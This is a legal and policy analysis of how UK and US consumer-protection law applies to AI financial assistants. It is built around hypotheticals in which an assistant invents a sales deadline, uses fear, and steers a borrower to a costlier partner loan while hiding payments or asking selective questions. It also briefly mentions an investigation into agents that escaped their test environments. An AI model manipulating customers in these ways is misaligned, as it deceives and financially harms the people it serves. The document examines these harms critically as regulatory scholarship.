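An authorised UK firm that deployed the assistant would probably argue that the model invented the deadline against the firm's wishes. That could be a good defence to an allegation of bad faith if the deadline appeared once and the firm caught it quickly. It is a weak defence under the rule on foreseeable harm, because Mills describes plausible but false outputs as a known weakness of these models. A prudent firm would therefore expect invented facts and check for them before letting an assistant sell anything.

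The firm would next argue that shares always carry a risk of loss. But whether it could reasonably believe that the customer had accepted this risk depends partly on how well it communicated and whether it sold the product lawfully. An assistant that hurried the customer with a false deadline undermines this defence. The extra charge is not a risk, since the customer is certain to pay it.

The rule on financial objectives applies to the 20,000. An advisory firm may rely on the objectives a customer discloses, unless it should know that they are plainly out of date, inaccurate or incomplete. Here, though, the assistant ignored an objective the customer had disclosed. A firm that knows of a specific objective should consider how to support it.

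| Rule | What goes wrong in INVESTMENT | Evidence the firm would need |
|---|---|---|
| **Good faith** | The false deadline, and using fear to create demand for the fund | The assistant's instructions and training targets; tests for pressure before launch; what the firm did when it first found a false deadline |
| **Foreseeable harm** | Two-year money goes into shares, at a charge of 1.5% | Tests on customers who need cash soon; proof that this customer understood the risk; the reasons for choosing this fund over cheaper ones |
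| **Financial objectives** | The assistant disregards the need for 20,000 | A transcript in which the assistant addresses the need; a working way to tell customers that the firm has nothing suitable |

Failing to mention the index fund is harder to classify. Customers must have the information they need to make informed decisions, and good faith includes "open dealing", so leaving out the cheaper fund probably breaches the Duty if both funds are on the deployer's platform. The case for a breach is weaker if the deployer openly sells only its own funds.

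LOAN also falls under the Duty if the deployer is an authorised credit broker. In an example from FG22/5, an investment platform must check whether its own remuneration makes a fund poor value, and the same reasoning applies to a broker paid by a lender. The fault here lies mainly in steering the customer to a loan at 29% when they can borrow at 14%, since the 29% loan could still be fair value for someone whom cheaper lenders have turned down. The broker knows that the customer wants to clear a debt, and its recommendation adds about 1,670 to the cost of doing so.

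### Barriers, friction and pressure to stay

Firms can also influence customers by making some choices tiresome, which behavioural researchers call sludge. The FCA's *PRIN 2A The Consumer Duty* forbids unreasonable barriers to switching, complaining, claiming or cancelling. A firm is unlikely to comply if customers wait disproportionately longer on the phone to cancel a product than to buy one.

Mortgage Solutions (2022) reported an example from the FCA in which a firm puts customers through a lengthy process on a call while encouraging them not to switch. The FCA considered this an unreasonable barrier if it stops customers pursuing their financial objectives. A chatbot could do the same at almost no cost. For example, the customer in INVESTMENT might ask to sell the fund a week later and get six messages about the danger of missing a recovery.

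The same rules require a firm to slow customers down enough to give them "sufficient opportunity to understand and assess their options". A deadline of tonight rushes the customer, so INVESTMENT probably breaches this rule even if the offer really ends then, unless the firm gives the customer enough time some other way.

The FCA research paper *Digital design for financial products and services* (2025) examines sludge and deceptive design. It reports evidence that obscured information can harm customers, and that simpler, better-timed information can help. The FCA published examples of good and poor digital design the same month. Both publications concern online journeys, in which every customer can see much the same screens. A conversation has no fixed layout to inspect, but Handbook rules on one-to-one dialogue partly cover it. Where appropriate, a firm must tailor what it tells an individual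 customer and ask whether they understand, particularly before a decision. The rule's examples are branch visits, phone calls and "other interactive dialogue", the last of which seems broad enough to include a chatbot.

### Vulnerable customers

The FCA treats people as vulnerable if their circumstances make them especially susceptible to harm, for example through poor health, bereavement, low savings or little experience with money. The Handbook mentions older customers as more likely to have such characteristics. The 62-year-old customer in INVESTMENT could be vulnerable if they have no other income or little understanding of funds, but their age alone doesn't make them so. The borrower in LOAN may be vulnerable because of their debts.

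Firms should help frontline staff recognise signs of vulnerability and make it easy for customers to disclose their needs. An assistant could be good at both, because people may type what they would be embarrassed to tell a bank clerk, and software can pick up the same signs in every conversation.

An assistant that infers that a customer is anxious can slow down and explain, but it can also use that information to press harder. Mills lists "personalised manipulation" among the risks of highly personalised services, alongside bias, opaque pricing and the exploitation of vulnerabilities. To show that it used the information properly, a firm would need to compare its assistant's recommendations to customers who mention a worry with those to similar customers who do not.

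### The duty to monitor outcomes

A firm must regularly monitor its customers' results, find the root causes of poor results and act on them. Its board must review a report on this at least once a year. The monitoring must also show whether any group of customers does worse than another group with the same product.

To see why the comparison between groups is important, suppose an assistant sells a share fund to 10,000 people, 300 of whom need the money within two years.

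| Customers | Number | Sold at a loss within two years | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need the money soon | 300 | 180 | 60% |
| Everyone else | 9,700 | 291 | 3% |
| **All customers** | **10,000** | **471** | **4.7%** |

A board that saw only the last row would have little reason to worry. The firm can produce the first row only if it recorded who needed the money soon, and it can't record this if the assistant never asks.

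Where appropriate, firms must also test communications before customers receive them. A firm can do this with a letter, but a language model writes each reply during the conversation, so the firm can only test the assistant on sample conversations and then monitor real ones. According to the Handbook, customers who respond in a notably different way than the firm expected may not have understood the message. The guidance particularly concerns low response rates, but a sudden rise in sales of the most expensive fund is an equally good reason to suspect misunderstanding.

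Firms must reflect the Duty in their incentives "at all levels", and should not pay staff in ways that conflict with it. Read narrowly, these provisions cover people, not a model's training targets. This gap matters less than the similar one in Regulation Best Interest, because the Duty's rule on foreseeable harm covers every aspect of how a firm designs, markets and sells a product.

In 2013 the FCA fined Lloyds TSB and Bank of Scotland about £28 million for poor control of their sales incentives, which included the risk of demotion for advisers who missed their targets and a bonus known as "a grand in your hand". The FCA did not have to prove what any adviser said to a particular customer. A firm that trained its assistant to maximise sales, without controls, would invite the same criticism. The case predates the Duty, but under the Handbook the Duty sets a higher standard than the principles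 on customers' interests and communications that it displaced.

### Where greater autonomy strains the Duty

The Mills Review sorts AI systems into five levels of autonomy, each named for the role left to the human.

| Level and human role | Example in the review | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Operator** | AI summarises a product's terms | Inaccuracy; relying on the answer too much |
| **2. Collaborator** | AI and customer compare savings products together | Influence that resembles advice; weak challenge from the customer |
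| **3. Consultant** | AI builds a plan for switching and asks for preferences | The same, but stronger, since AI now leads |
| **4. Approver** | AI prepares a transfer for the customer to sign off | Permissions and safeguards that someone set badly in advance |
| **5. Observer** | AI carries out approved actions and logs them for review | Unclear consent and accountability; difficulty with audits and redress |

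Both conversations are at level 3, where the Duty works fairly well. The assistant recommends, the customer decides, and a transcript shows what they said. At level 5, the assistant in INVESTMENT might move the 60,000 itself, under a permission the customer gave months earlier. There would be no false deadline, because the customer would not be making a decision at that point. Any manipulation would have happened when the customer set the limits, perhaps through a default that allowed the assistant to "seek growth".

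That makes the rule on consumer understanding hard to apply. It requires firms to communicate in good time before a purchase, but a customer who has delegated the decision may not know a purchase is about to happen. Mills expects consent to become "more continuous and conditional". A firm would then have to show that the customer understood a range of possible actions, which is much harder than showing they understood one fund.

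AI also makes monitoring harder. Mills warns that models can give different answers to similar questions, that their performance can drift as products and customers change, and that human reviewers may be overloaded or defer to the software. A firm may learn little from a January test of an assistant whose model changed in March. The review says AI adds most to a firm's internal risks in outcome testing, governance and accountability. Freshfields expects growing pressure on several regimes, including the Duty, as AI moves from assisting people to acting for them.

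Mills nevertheless concludes that the framework is sound. The review received 140 written submissions, and respondents wanted clarity about the existing rules rather than new ones. Mills does not expect every service to reach level 5 and doubts that full autonomy would fit the current rules or public opinion. In Yonder's survey, 20% of adults said they would probably or definitely use a tool that acted by itself within preset instructions or goals.

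### What the FCA has told firms about AI

On 19 October 2026, the FCA responded to the demand for clarity by publishing *AI in financial services* (2026), a set of examples drawn from its supervision, its contact with industry, and its AI Lab, where firms can test systems with the regulator's support. A parliamentary committee had asked for comprehensive practical guidance by the end of the year. According to an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, reproduced in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), the examples cover the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience.

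EconoTimes reports that the examples add no new requirements and cover matters such as testing results across customer groups and assigning responsibility. They also contain a warning about "overreliance" on AI providers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*). For a deployer, overreliance could mean failing to test a model on its own products because the developer has assured it that the model does not manipulate people.

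In late November, the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. According to Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026), firms must be able to show how much autonomy their systems have, what risks follow, and how they control those risks in real time. The FCA again asked AI providers for disclaimers, but now wants operational safeguards to support them. It also warned that a business may need authorisation even if it describes itself as a technology provider, and that the FCA will use its powers against unauthorised services if necessary.

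On consent, the statement requires firms to establish how customers authorise transactions and whether they understand how much authority they have handed over (Business Quarter, *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI*, 2026). Separate guidance for consumers describes several approaches, including approving each transaction and letting the agent act within preset limits. A week later, the FCA outlined good and poor practice for agents and emphasised that they need clear limits (O'Hanlon, *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*, 2026).

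The FCA also wants firms to prepare for customers who use their own AI agents. A firm should work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has allowed it to do, and whether to accept payments that it orders. The Handbook requires a firm to give "a person" whom a customer has authorised to help with their affairs the same support as it gives the customer, but software is not a person. On a literal reading, a firm would not breach that rule by obstructing an agent that tries to switch the customer to a cheaper product. The general ban on unreasonable barriers would still protect the customer, though the firm could argue that the customer can still switch in the app.

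The FCA is working with industry and leading AI developers on a framework for AI agents' identity and authority, but there is no deadline for it. The regulator may act sooner through supervision. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that lawyers expect tougher supervision and enforcement after the FCA found failings in the use of AI at more than 200 financial companies.

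### Providers outside the Duty

Consumer law still applies to unauthorised apps and general-purpose assistants. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 bans unfair commercial practices by traders in general. These provisions took effect in April 2025, and the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) notes that they protect consumers from unfair online design. They apply whether a trader is promoting its own product or another business's.

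For most practices, the test has two parts. The practice must be of a prohibited kind, and it must be likely to make the average consumer take a decision about a product that they would not otherwise have taken. The main prohibited kinds are:

- **Misleading actions,** which include false information and true information that the trader presents deceptively.
- **Misleading omissions,** which include leaving out information that consumers need for an informed decision and hiding the commercial purpose of a message.
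- **Aggressive practices,** which use harassment, coercion or undue influence.

Undue influence means exploiting a position of power over the consumer to apply pressure, with or without threats, in a way that significantly limits their ability to make an informed decision.

The Act also lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances. One is falsely stating that a product or its terms will be available only for a very limited time, to get an immediate decision and deprive consumers of the time to make an informed choice. The deadline in INVESTMENT fits this description closely, and the regulator would not have to prove that the deadline was likely to change anyone's decision.

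The Act is harder to apply to the use of fear. An assistant that keeps raising the danger of running out of money applies pressure, but it is unclear whether it holds a position of power over the customer. A court might find that it does if the customer has shared their bank records and come to depend on the assistant's judgement. That would be a new use of the concept, though, and the developer would point out that the customer can close the chat window.

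In LOAN, claiming that 29% is the best rate on offer would be a misleading action. Concealing the lender's payment while presenting the app as a neutral helper is probably a misleading omission. Whether the app must also mention the loan at 14% depends on what it claims to do. A lender's own assistant can normally omit rivals' loans, but an app that promises to find the best loan cannot easily do so.

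The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's main consumer law enforcer, has dealt with both problems. In 2019 six hotel booking sites, including Expedia and Booking.com, agreed to change how they worked after the CMA investigated pressure selling and the effect of commission on search results. At that time the CMA had to go to court to establish a breach. Under the 2024 Act it can decide itself that a trader has broken the law, fine the trader up to 10% of worldwide turnover, and order compensation. In November 2025 it opened its first cases under these powers, including one about whether the retailer Wayfair's time-limited sales had ended when it said they would.

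The FCA can take traders to court under the Act, but it cannot make such decisions or impose such fines itself. This helps explain why Mills suggested that the FCA seek direct powers. The CMA is also a member of the DRCF, whose regulators recently published a joint statement on personal AI agents.

The biggest difference between the Act and the Duty may be the Act's "average consumer" test. If a practice targets a particular group, the test uses the average member of that group, and the Act makes allowance for people whose age, health, credulity or circumstances make them vulnerable. But if an assistant finds the one argument that works on a particular customer, the targeted group may be just that customer. An examiner could avoid this problem by showing that the assistant treats many similar customers the same way. Under the Duty, the examiner wouldn't have to show this, because its three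 rules apply to individuals whenever a firm deals with them individually.

### Are these duties too vague?

Firms have welcomed the FCA's promise not to write AI-specific rules, but Latham & Watkins reports that they find it hard to apply existing rules to new situations. For example, a compliance officer can't tell from the statement that a firm must not "inappropriately" manipulate customers how many times an assistant may mention running out of money. This uncertainty can lead a careful firm to withdraw a useful assistant while a less careful firm keeps offering one.

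The FCA relies on broad duties mainly because AI is changing quickly. Ashley Alder, who chairs the FCA, called the approach "critical" to keeping pace. Mills counted more than 20 new frontier models between late 2025 and July 2026. An industry commentator in Retail Banker International welcomed the decision not to create a separate AI rulebook that could become outdated. In December 2025, Jessica Rusu told Reuters that the FCA would apply the Duty and its rules on senior managers' responsibility to AI agents (The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025)).

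The Duty's coverage of manipulation also supports the FCA's position. A rulebook written in 2023 would probably have banned false claims and hidden advertising, but not an assistant that asks only the questions that lead to the sponsor's product. The Duty already covers this, because a firm that designs its questions this way is not dealing openly with customers or supporting their objectives.

The complaint is stronger for borderline cases. An invented deadline is clearly wrong, but the words "inappropriately" and "unfairly" don't tell firms when a true warning becomes pressure or when a short list of options becomes concealment. The 2024 Act offers a partial model because it combines a general test with a list of practices that are always unfair. The FCA could do something similar within the Duty by publishing whole sample conversations and marking where each one goes wrong, as its perimeter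 guidance already does for advice with shorter examples. This would help firms without tying the rules to a particular technology, and outdated examples would be much easier to replace than rules.

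## Applying the US tests for deception and unfairness

US consumer law relies on broad words too, but decades of cases have turned "deceptive" and "unfair" into tests with fixed elements. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans both kinds of practice. The FTC explained how it interprets the ban in letters to Congress on unfairness (1980) and deception (1983). Congress added the unfairness test to section 5 in 1994. Dodd-Frank repeats that test almost word for word for consumer finance in 12 USC 5531(c), part of the U.S. Code's *Prohibiting unfair, deceptive, or abusive acts or practices* (2024), which also has a separate test for abusive conduct. Neither statute defines "deceptive", so its meaning still comes mostly from the 1983 letter.

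The Federal Reserve tells its bank examiners that the two tests are independent, so a practice can fail either or both. LOAN shows how they differ. We assume here that the deployer is a loan comparison app, not a bank, so the FTC has jurisdiction over it.

### The three elements of deception

The FTC (1983) finds deception when three conditions hold:

- A representation, omission or practice is likely to mislead.
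- It is likely to mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably in the circumstances.
- It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer chooses or does.

A practice that misleads a significant minority of reasonable people is deceptive even if most people are not fooled. If a message has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is responsible for the false one. But the seller is not responsible for every misunderstanding. In the FTC's example, an American baker who sells Danish pastry does not deceive the few people who may think it all comes from Denmark.

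Materiality is rarely hard to show in finance. The FTC presumes that express claims and information about cost are material, and a statement about an interest rate is usually both.

### Net impression

The FTC judges the net impression of a whole advertisement or course of dealing, "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately", so a set of true statements can be deceptive. Listerine's label said that the mouthwash killed germs by the million and mentioned colds and sore throats immediately afterwards. The FTC held that the two phrases together gave readers the impression that Listerine could prevent or cure colds.

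Net impression also limits what a disclaimer can do. In the 1970s the FTC brought a case against Peacock Buick, a car dealer whose contracts stated that buyers did not need credit life insurance to get finance. The dealer argued that this ruled out deception, but the FTC disagreed because customers testified that sales staff had in some instances talked them into ignoring the statement. An assistant's replies can likewise lead customers to ignore small print under the chat window. If the assistant in LOAN has told the customer they won't find a better rate, "compare before you borrow" at the bottom of the screen is unlikely to protect the deployer from a finding of deception.

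Calling a recommendation an opinion may not protect the deployer. The FTC generally treats expert opinion as a statement of fact, because consumers can usually rely on it. A deployer that markets its assistant as a loan expert would find it hard to argue that "this is the right loan for you" was only an opinion. A seller who makes an objective claim also implies that there is a reasonable basis for it, so an assistant that calls a loan good value implies that someone compared it with others.

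### Why intent is not an element

For deception, the FTC asks whether a practice is likely to mislead, and does not have to show that it misled anyone. For unfairness, it asks about injury. The seller's intent is not part of either test.

A company's knowledge can still matter. If a seller knew, or should have known, that an ordinary customer would need a missing fact to judge the product, the FTC presumes that the fact is material. Certain civil penalties under section 5(m) of the FTC Act (U.S. Code, 2018) also depend on what the company knew, so an accidental deception may cost the company less, though it is still a violation.

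### Is LOAN deceptive?

If the assistant says that 29% is the best rate available, it makes a false express claim about cost, and the FTC needs little else to prove deception. It is more likely that the assistant says nothing false but never mentions the loan at 14%, and deception is harder to prove in that case.

Under the 1983 letter, an omission is deceptive when it fails to correct a false impression created by the seller's words or the circumstances of the sale. Leaving out information that would help consumers is not deceptive in itself. Whether an app's omission is deceptive therefore depends on what the app led the customer to expect, as it does under the UK's 2024 Act. An app that promises to find the right loan implies that it will look for cheaper ones, whereas a lender's own assistant does not.

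The FTC sometimes needs evidence of what consumers expect. It once dismissed a complaint that shoppers in Alaska took a company's unmarked crafts for the handmade work of Alaska Natives, because nobody had shown that shoppers believed this. A deployer could similarly cite the widespread worry in Yonder's survey that AI will favour companies' products, and argue that silence about payments doesn't mislead people who already expect bias. But a general worry about AI is different from knowing that a particular lender pays the app, and the FTC has to show only that a significant minority of consumers trusted the recommendation.

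The hidden payment is a separate problem. The FTC's policy (2016) applies the same deception test to advertising that looks like non-commercial content. A paid recommendation that an AI assistant presents as neutral advice fits that description well.

### The unfairness test

By its own account, the FTC misused its unfairness power in the 1970s to legislate against what it saw as violations of public policy, which alarmed Congress, and then almost entirely avoided using the power in the 1990s. The modern test is a reaction to the 1970s and focuses on injury. Under FTC (1980), the injury must be substantial, consumers must be unable to reasonably avoid it, and benefits to consumers or competition must not outweigh it. Public policy can count as evidence but, since 1994, cannot be the primary basis for a finding of unfairness.

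Substantial injury usually means monetary harm. The FTC does not ordinarily count emotional impact, so the fear in INVESTMENT would not ordinarily qualify. The FTC does object to undue influence over highly susceptible people, such as cancer patients offered a fraudulent cure, but it says it acts only against "substantial coercive-like practices" that cause significant injury. An assistant that keeps mentioning poverty in old age probably does not meet that standard. The charges the customer then pays are much easier to count as substantial injury.

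In LOAN, 1,670 is a serious loss for someone who owes 6,000. An injury can also be substantial if it does "a small harm to a large number of people", and assistants talk to many people. If 10,000 customers take the partner's loan and 4,000 of them could have borrowed elsewhere at 14%, only those 4,000 have lost anything by being steered.

| Partner's rate | Extra cost per customer over three years | Extra cost for 4,000 customers |
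|---|---|---|
| 29% | about 1,670 | about 6.7 million |
| 15% | about 105 | about 420,000 |

In the bottom row, each customer loses about 3 a month, and hardly any would notice or complain. Together they lose 420,000. An examiner who waited for complaints or looked only at single conversations would miss this loss.

### Could the customer have asked?

The deployer's best defence against a claim of unfairness is that the customer could have asked, "Is there anything cheaper?" The FTC normally expects people to survey the alternatives, and asking takes little effort. In the flight tests by Maier and colleagues, adding one sentence almost eliminated sponsored recommendations.

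But the test is about what consumers can *reasonably* avoid. The FTC notes that people can in some sense avoid any injury, for example by hiring independent experts to test every product, and it does not expect them to go that far. Asking an assistant a question is much easier than hiring an expert, but customers have no reason to ask. Someone who opens an app that promises to find them a loan will assume the app has already compared the options. The FTC lists withholding critical price information among the practices that prevent people from choosing freely. It took a similar view of car companies that kept surplus money after reselling repossessed cars, because borrowers had no practical way to find out.

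Asking the assistant might not work anyway. An examiner can check this by rerunning the conversation with the question added. If the assistant promptly names the 14% loan, the deployer's defence improves, although most customers will still never have asked. If it changes the subject, or can see only the partner's product, the defence fails.

The last element is whether the benefits of the practice outweigh the injury. The FTC weighs the benefits of the specific practice it is challenging, which here is the silence about the cheaper loan. The deployer would say that commissions pay for a free app, which is a real benefit, but the app could stay free without that silence if other lenders also paid. If the partner pays 300 for each borrower, the customer loses 1,670 so that the app can earn 300, which is a very inefficient way to fund an app. The FTC also considers what a remedy would cost,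 and accepts that prices can sometimes be lower when buyers get less technical data, but showing a second interest rate costs almost nothing.

| Version of LOAN | Deceptive? | Unfair? |
|---|---|---|
| App says 29% is the best rate available | Yes | Probably, since customers who believe it have no reason to look further |
| App promises to find the right loan, recommends the partner's and omits the 14% loan | Probably, if customers think it compared loans | Probably |
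| App lists both loans with their rates, puts the partner's first and hides the payment | Not about the price, but possibly about why that loan comes first | Probably not, since the cheaper loan is in plain view |
| A lender's own assistant offers its 29% loan and ignores rivals | Probably not | Probably not |

### Credit Karma's experiments

The FTC has already applied section 5 to a financial app that steered its users. Credit Karma lets people monitor their credit scores, and it held more than 2,500 pieces of data on each user, which it used to recommend credit cards and other products. According to the FTC (2022), between February 2018 and April 2021 the company told many users that they were "pre-approved" for cards or had "90% odds" of approval. For many of these offers, lenders turned down almost a third of the people who applied. Those people had wasted their time, and in many cases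 the credit check lowered their scores.

Credit Karma ran A/B tests, which show different versions of a screen to different users and count the clicks. More people clicked on "pre-approved" than on "excellent" odds. The FTC used this result as evidence that Credit Karma knew "pre-approved" conveyed a false certainty. The tests are also strong evidence of materiality, because they show that the word changed what people did. Credit Karma's training materials for customer service staff listed "I was declined for a pre-approved credit card offer" as a common complaint.

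The FTC charged deception and did not allege unfairness. Its order required Credit Karma to pay $3 million for affected consumers, stop misrepresenting the odds of approval, and keep records of its market research and user testing, including A/B tests. The commissioners approved the order 5–0. The case ended in a settlement, so no court ruled on the FTC's theory.

The record-keeping requirement is the part most relevant to assistants. A deployer that trains a model on which replies lead to a sale is in effect running thousands of A/B tests without anyone recording which phrases won. The training data and sales figures would then be the closest equivalent to Credit Karma's test results, and deleting them would destroy the best evidence of what the assistant had learned.

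### When every customer sees different words

Credit Karma's users saw a limited set of phrases, but an AI assistant writes a new reply each time, so the FTC could not show a judge a single advertisement and ask what it conveys.

Cases about door-to-door and showroom sales had the same problem, and nobody recorded those conversations, so the FTC often relied on customers' testimony. A deployer's transcripts are much better evidence. Suppose an examiner reads a random 400 of the 10,000 conversations that ended in the partner's loan, and 60 of them contain a false claim that 29% is the best rate. That is 15%, so allowing for sampling error, the assistant probably made the claim to between 1,150 and 1,850 customers. The examiner can also treat the steering itself as the practice. If every conversation ran under the same instruction to favour the partner, the deployer did the same thing in each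 one, even if the wording varied.

Personalisation also makes it harder to say who the reasonable consumer is. When a seller targets a group, such as older people, the FTC judges the practice from the perspective of a reasonable member of that group. In a case about land sales, it judged the seller's statements by the "sophistication and understanding" of the people they were aimed at. An assistant with data showing that a borrower is frightened and behind on payments is targeting someone more specific than a member of a broad group. The 1983 letter also cites a common-law rule under which a fact is material if the speaker knows that the particular listener is likely to think it important. That rule fits an assistant with access to the customer's bank records, since these can show what is likely to matter to that customer.

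### When every statement is true

Advertisers have always chosen flattering facts, but they had to give everyone the same ones. An assistant can tell a customer who worries about monthly bills that the loan costs 251 a month, and tell one who hates uncertainty that it ends in exactly three years. Both statements are true, but neither customer is told that the total is 9,052.

The net impression test can cover a selective presentation of facts if it leaves the customer with a false belief. If it only leaves the customer uninformed, unfairness is the better test. The FTC applied the unfairness test to home insulation, where buyers could choose badly even if sellers said nothing false, because there was no standard measure of how well a product worked. It required sellers to test their products by a set method and disclose the result in their advertising. The same reasoning would support a rule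 requiring AI loan assistants to state the total repayable alongside the monthly payment.

Selective questions like those in Li's simulations are harder to catch under either test, because the transcript can look fine.

### What the FTC has said about AI

The FTC's clearest warning about assistants like the one in LOAN is *The Luring Test*, a May 2023 post on its business blog by Atleson, an FTC attorney. It describes chatbots that "deliberately or not" steer people into harmful decisions about money, health or work. Atleson wrote that people should know when an answer steers them to a product because of a commercial relationship. In March 2025, under new leadership, the FTC deleted more than 300 posts, most of them from Lina Khan's time as chair, according to Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan's Thoughts on AI*. Atleson's post dates from that time, and a copy survives on a New York University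 website. Deleting a blog post does not change section 5, but companies can reasonably take it as a signal about enforcement.

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's current chair, has a narrower view of unfairness. In 2024 he dissented when the FTC imposed an order on Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. He argued that unfairness requires proof of substantial injury that consumers cannot avoid. The FTC cancelled the order in 2025. This narrower view helps developers of general tools that other people misuse. It would do little for the deployer in LOAN, which runs the assistant itself and whose customers have measurable losses.

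In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they assess the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers. Its next major statement, a policy proposed on 1 July 2026, was about accuracy. Under the proposal, an AI company could be deceiving consumers if it secretly steers a model's answers away from what they reasonably expect. The FTC (2026) presented the policy as a response to "ideological" steering and to state laws such as Colorado's, and voted 2–0 to release it for public comment.

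The reasoning is much broader than that purpose. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) refers to companies that steer outputs "for various reasons", which surely include a lender's commission. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* notes that the statement extends deception from claims about AI products to how companies design and optimise the models. That would cover a deployer that trained its assistant to prefer a partner's loans and never said so. But according to Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026), wrong answers caused by real technical limits would not break section 5 by themselves, though overstating a model's accuracy might. The deployer in INVESTMENT could try to present its false deadline as that kind of error, but the defence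 would be weak if the assistant's errors kept helping sales.

The digital rights group EFF (2026) argues that the proposal violates the First Amendment by making the FTC the judge of which AI outputs are accurate enough, and that it exceeds the FTC's powers under section 5. A group of State Attorneys General (2026) agree that consumers value accuracy but dispute the FTC's account of how AI models work and how state and federal law fit together. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) objects that the FTC has not identified a deceived consumer. These objections are much stronger against political steering than against paid steering. In LOAN a consumer is deceived, and the FTC can see that 29% is more than 14% without adopting an official view of the truth.

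Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, reports that Ferguson has since rejected the idea that a company can blame its AI agent. At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, Ferguson compared the agent to a tool that does what someone tells it to. Ferguson added that "audit trails tell the real story", which Zweifel-Keegan takes to mean that companies will need detailed logs of who authorised each task and within what limits. A useful log for a loan assistant would also record which loans the assistant could see when it recommended the one at 29%. The FTC has also reportedly opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI evaluator METR, but it concerns safety controls, data handling and agents that escaped their test environments, not financial advice.

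## Applying the US test for abusive conduct

A company can exploit its customers' trust without clearly misleading them or causing an injury large enough to count as unfair. Sheila Bair, then chair of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, told Congress in 2007 that unfairness "can be a restrictive legal standard" and suggested adding the word "abusive". Congress added it in the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010, after a financial crisis in which lenders profited from mortgages that borrowers could not repay.

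Under section 5531(d) of title 12 of the U.S. Code, the CFPB can call a practice abusive only on one of these grounds:

- **Interference:** it materially interferes with a consumer's ability to understand a term or condition of a financial product or service.
- **Lack of understanding:** it takes unreasonable advantage of a consumer's failure to understand the product's material risks, costs or conditions.
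- **Inability:** it takes unreasonable advantage of a consumer's inability to protect their own interests when choosing or using the product.
- **Reliance:** it takes unreasonable advantage of a consumer's reasonable reliance on a covered person to act in the consumer's interests.

The CFPB's *Policy Statement on Abusive Acts or Practices* (April 2023) is the fullest official explanation of these grounds. The CFPB withdrew it in 2025, but it draws on dozens of earlier cases and is still the best guide to how an enforcer might argue.

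### Interfering with understanding

The first ground covers companies that interfere with customers' understanding of a term by hiding it in fine print, describing it in jargon, or drawing attention away from it with something more prominent. Under the CFPB's 2023 interpretation, an enforcer can prove interference by showing that the company intended it, but intent isn't required. The enforcer can instead show that confusion was the natural consequence or that customers actually failed to understand.

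Some older cases apply well to chatbots. In 2016 the CFPB alleged that All American Check Cashing made its staff count out money on top of the receipt so that customers would not see the fee. In 2020 it issued an order against TD Bank because staff had described an overdraft service in a misleading or incomplete way, and the bank gave customers the written terms only after they had agreed to it. An assistant could do the same by describing a loan as "251 a month", getting the customer to agree, and only then showing a document with the total of 9,052.

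This ground clearly applies in LOAN only if the assistant obscures something about the partner's loan. Another lender's 14% offer is not a term or condition of that loan. But loan broking and financial advice are also financial services under the Act, so an enforcer could treat the app's recommendations as the service in question. The app's preference for lenders that pay it would then be a hidden condition of that service.

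### Exploiting confusion or weakness

The second ground applies even if the company did not cause the customer's confusion. In the CFPB's view, the confusion need not be reasonable or widespread either, whereas the deception test protects only reasonable consumers. The CFPB also distinguished knowing that something is possible from understanding it. A customer in LOAN may suspect that apps favour their sponsors, as many people in Yonder's survey did, without knowing that this lender pays this app.

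When a deal has serious costs and almost no benefit, an enforcer can sometimes infer that the people who accepted it probably did not understand it. Few people would knowingly pay 1,670 extra to borrow the same 6,000 for the same three years, so the customer's choice is evidence that they did not know about the cheaper loan. The deployer could answer that the customer understood the 29% rate, and that the statute does not mention knowledge of competitors' prices. The best response is again the argument about the app's own service.

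The third ground concerns customers who have no practical way to protect themselves. The CFPB's examples are people who cannot choose their debt collector, who would have to take steps they don't know about, or who would find it very hard to leave. This is probably the weakest ground in LOAN, because the customer can open another app. It would be stronger if the assistant had already taken out the loan under a general permission, or if the customer could cancel only by persuading the same assistant to do it.

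The CFPB described a milder version of that problem in a June 2023 research report on bank chatbots. The ten largest US commercial banks all used chatbots, and the CFPB estimated that about 37% of the population had interacted with a bank's chatbot in 2022. It warned about inaccurate answers and "doom loops", in which a customer cannot get past the chatbot to a person. The report was about poor service more than sales, and most of those chatbots were much less capable than current assistants. But a customer who cannot dispute a charge because they are stuck in a doom loop is still a good example of someone unable to protect their interests.

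### Relying on an assistant that serves someone else

The last ground comes closest to the main worry about AI financial assistants, that one may sound like the customer's adviser while secretly working for a seller. Because this ground covers the betrayal of trust directly, an enforcer does not have to find a false sentence in the transcript or prove substantial injury to the customer.

The CFPB applied this ground to software in February 2024. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2024-01* (2024) addressed comparison tools and lead generators, which sell lenders information about potential borrowers, and it expressly included chatbots. The CFPB's position was that the operator of such a tool can break the law by steering people towards products because of what the operator earns from them. The circular gave several examples of arrangements that can be abusive:

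- The tool puts a product where more people will see it, or labels it "featured", because the provider paid.
- It presents its list as fairly comprehensive when payments determined which products are on it.
- It asks about the customer's preferences, perhaps through a chatbot, and then presents as a "match" a product that fits them less well than another on the list.
- A provider pays only if it receives at least 1,000 applications in 14 days, and on day 13 the tool starts steering people to that provider to reach the target.

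The last example would be hard to detect from a single conversation. An examiner would have to compare the recommendations the assistant gave similar customers early and late in the payment period.

The circular's example about matching covers a tool that asks honest questions and then ignores the answers. In Li's simulations, the bias was in the choice of question, and the recommendation matched the shopper's answer. The example therefore does not quite cover selective questioning. The statute could, because a customer who relies on an assistant to act in their interests presumably also relies on it to ask about what matters.

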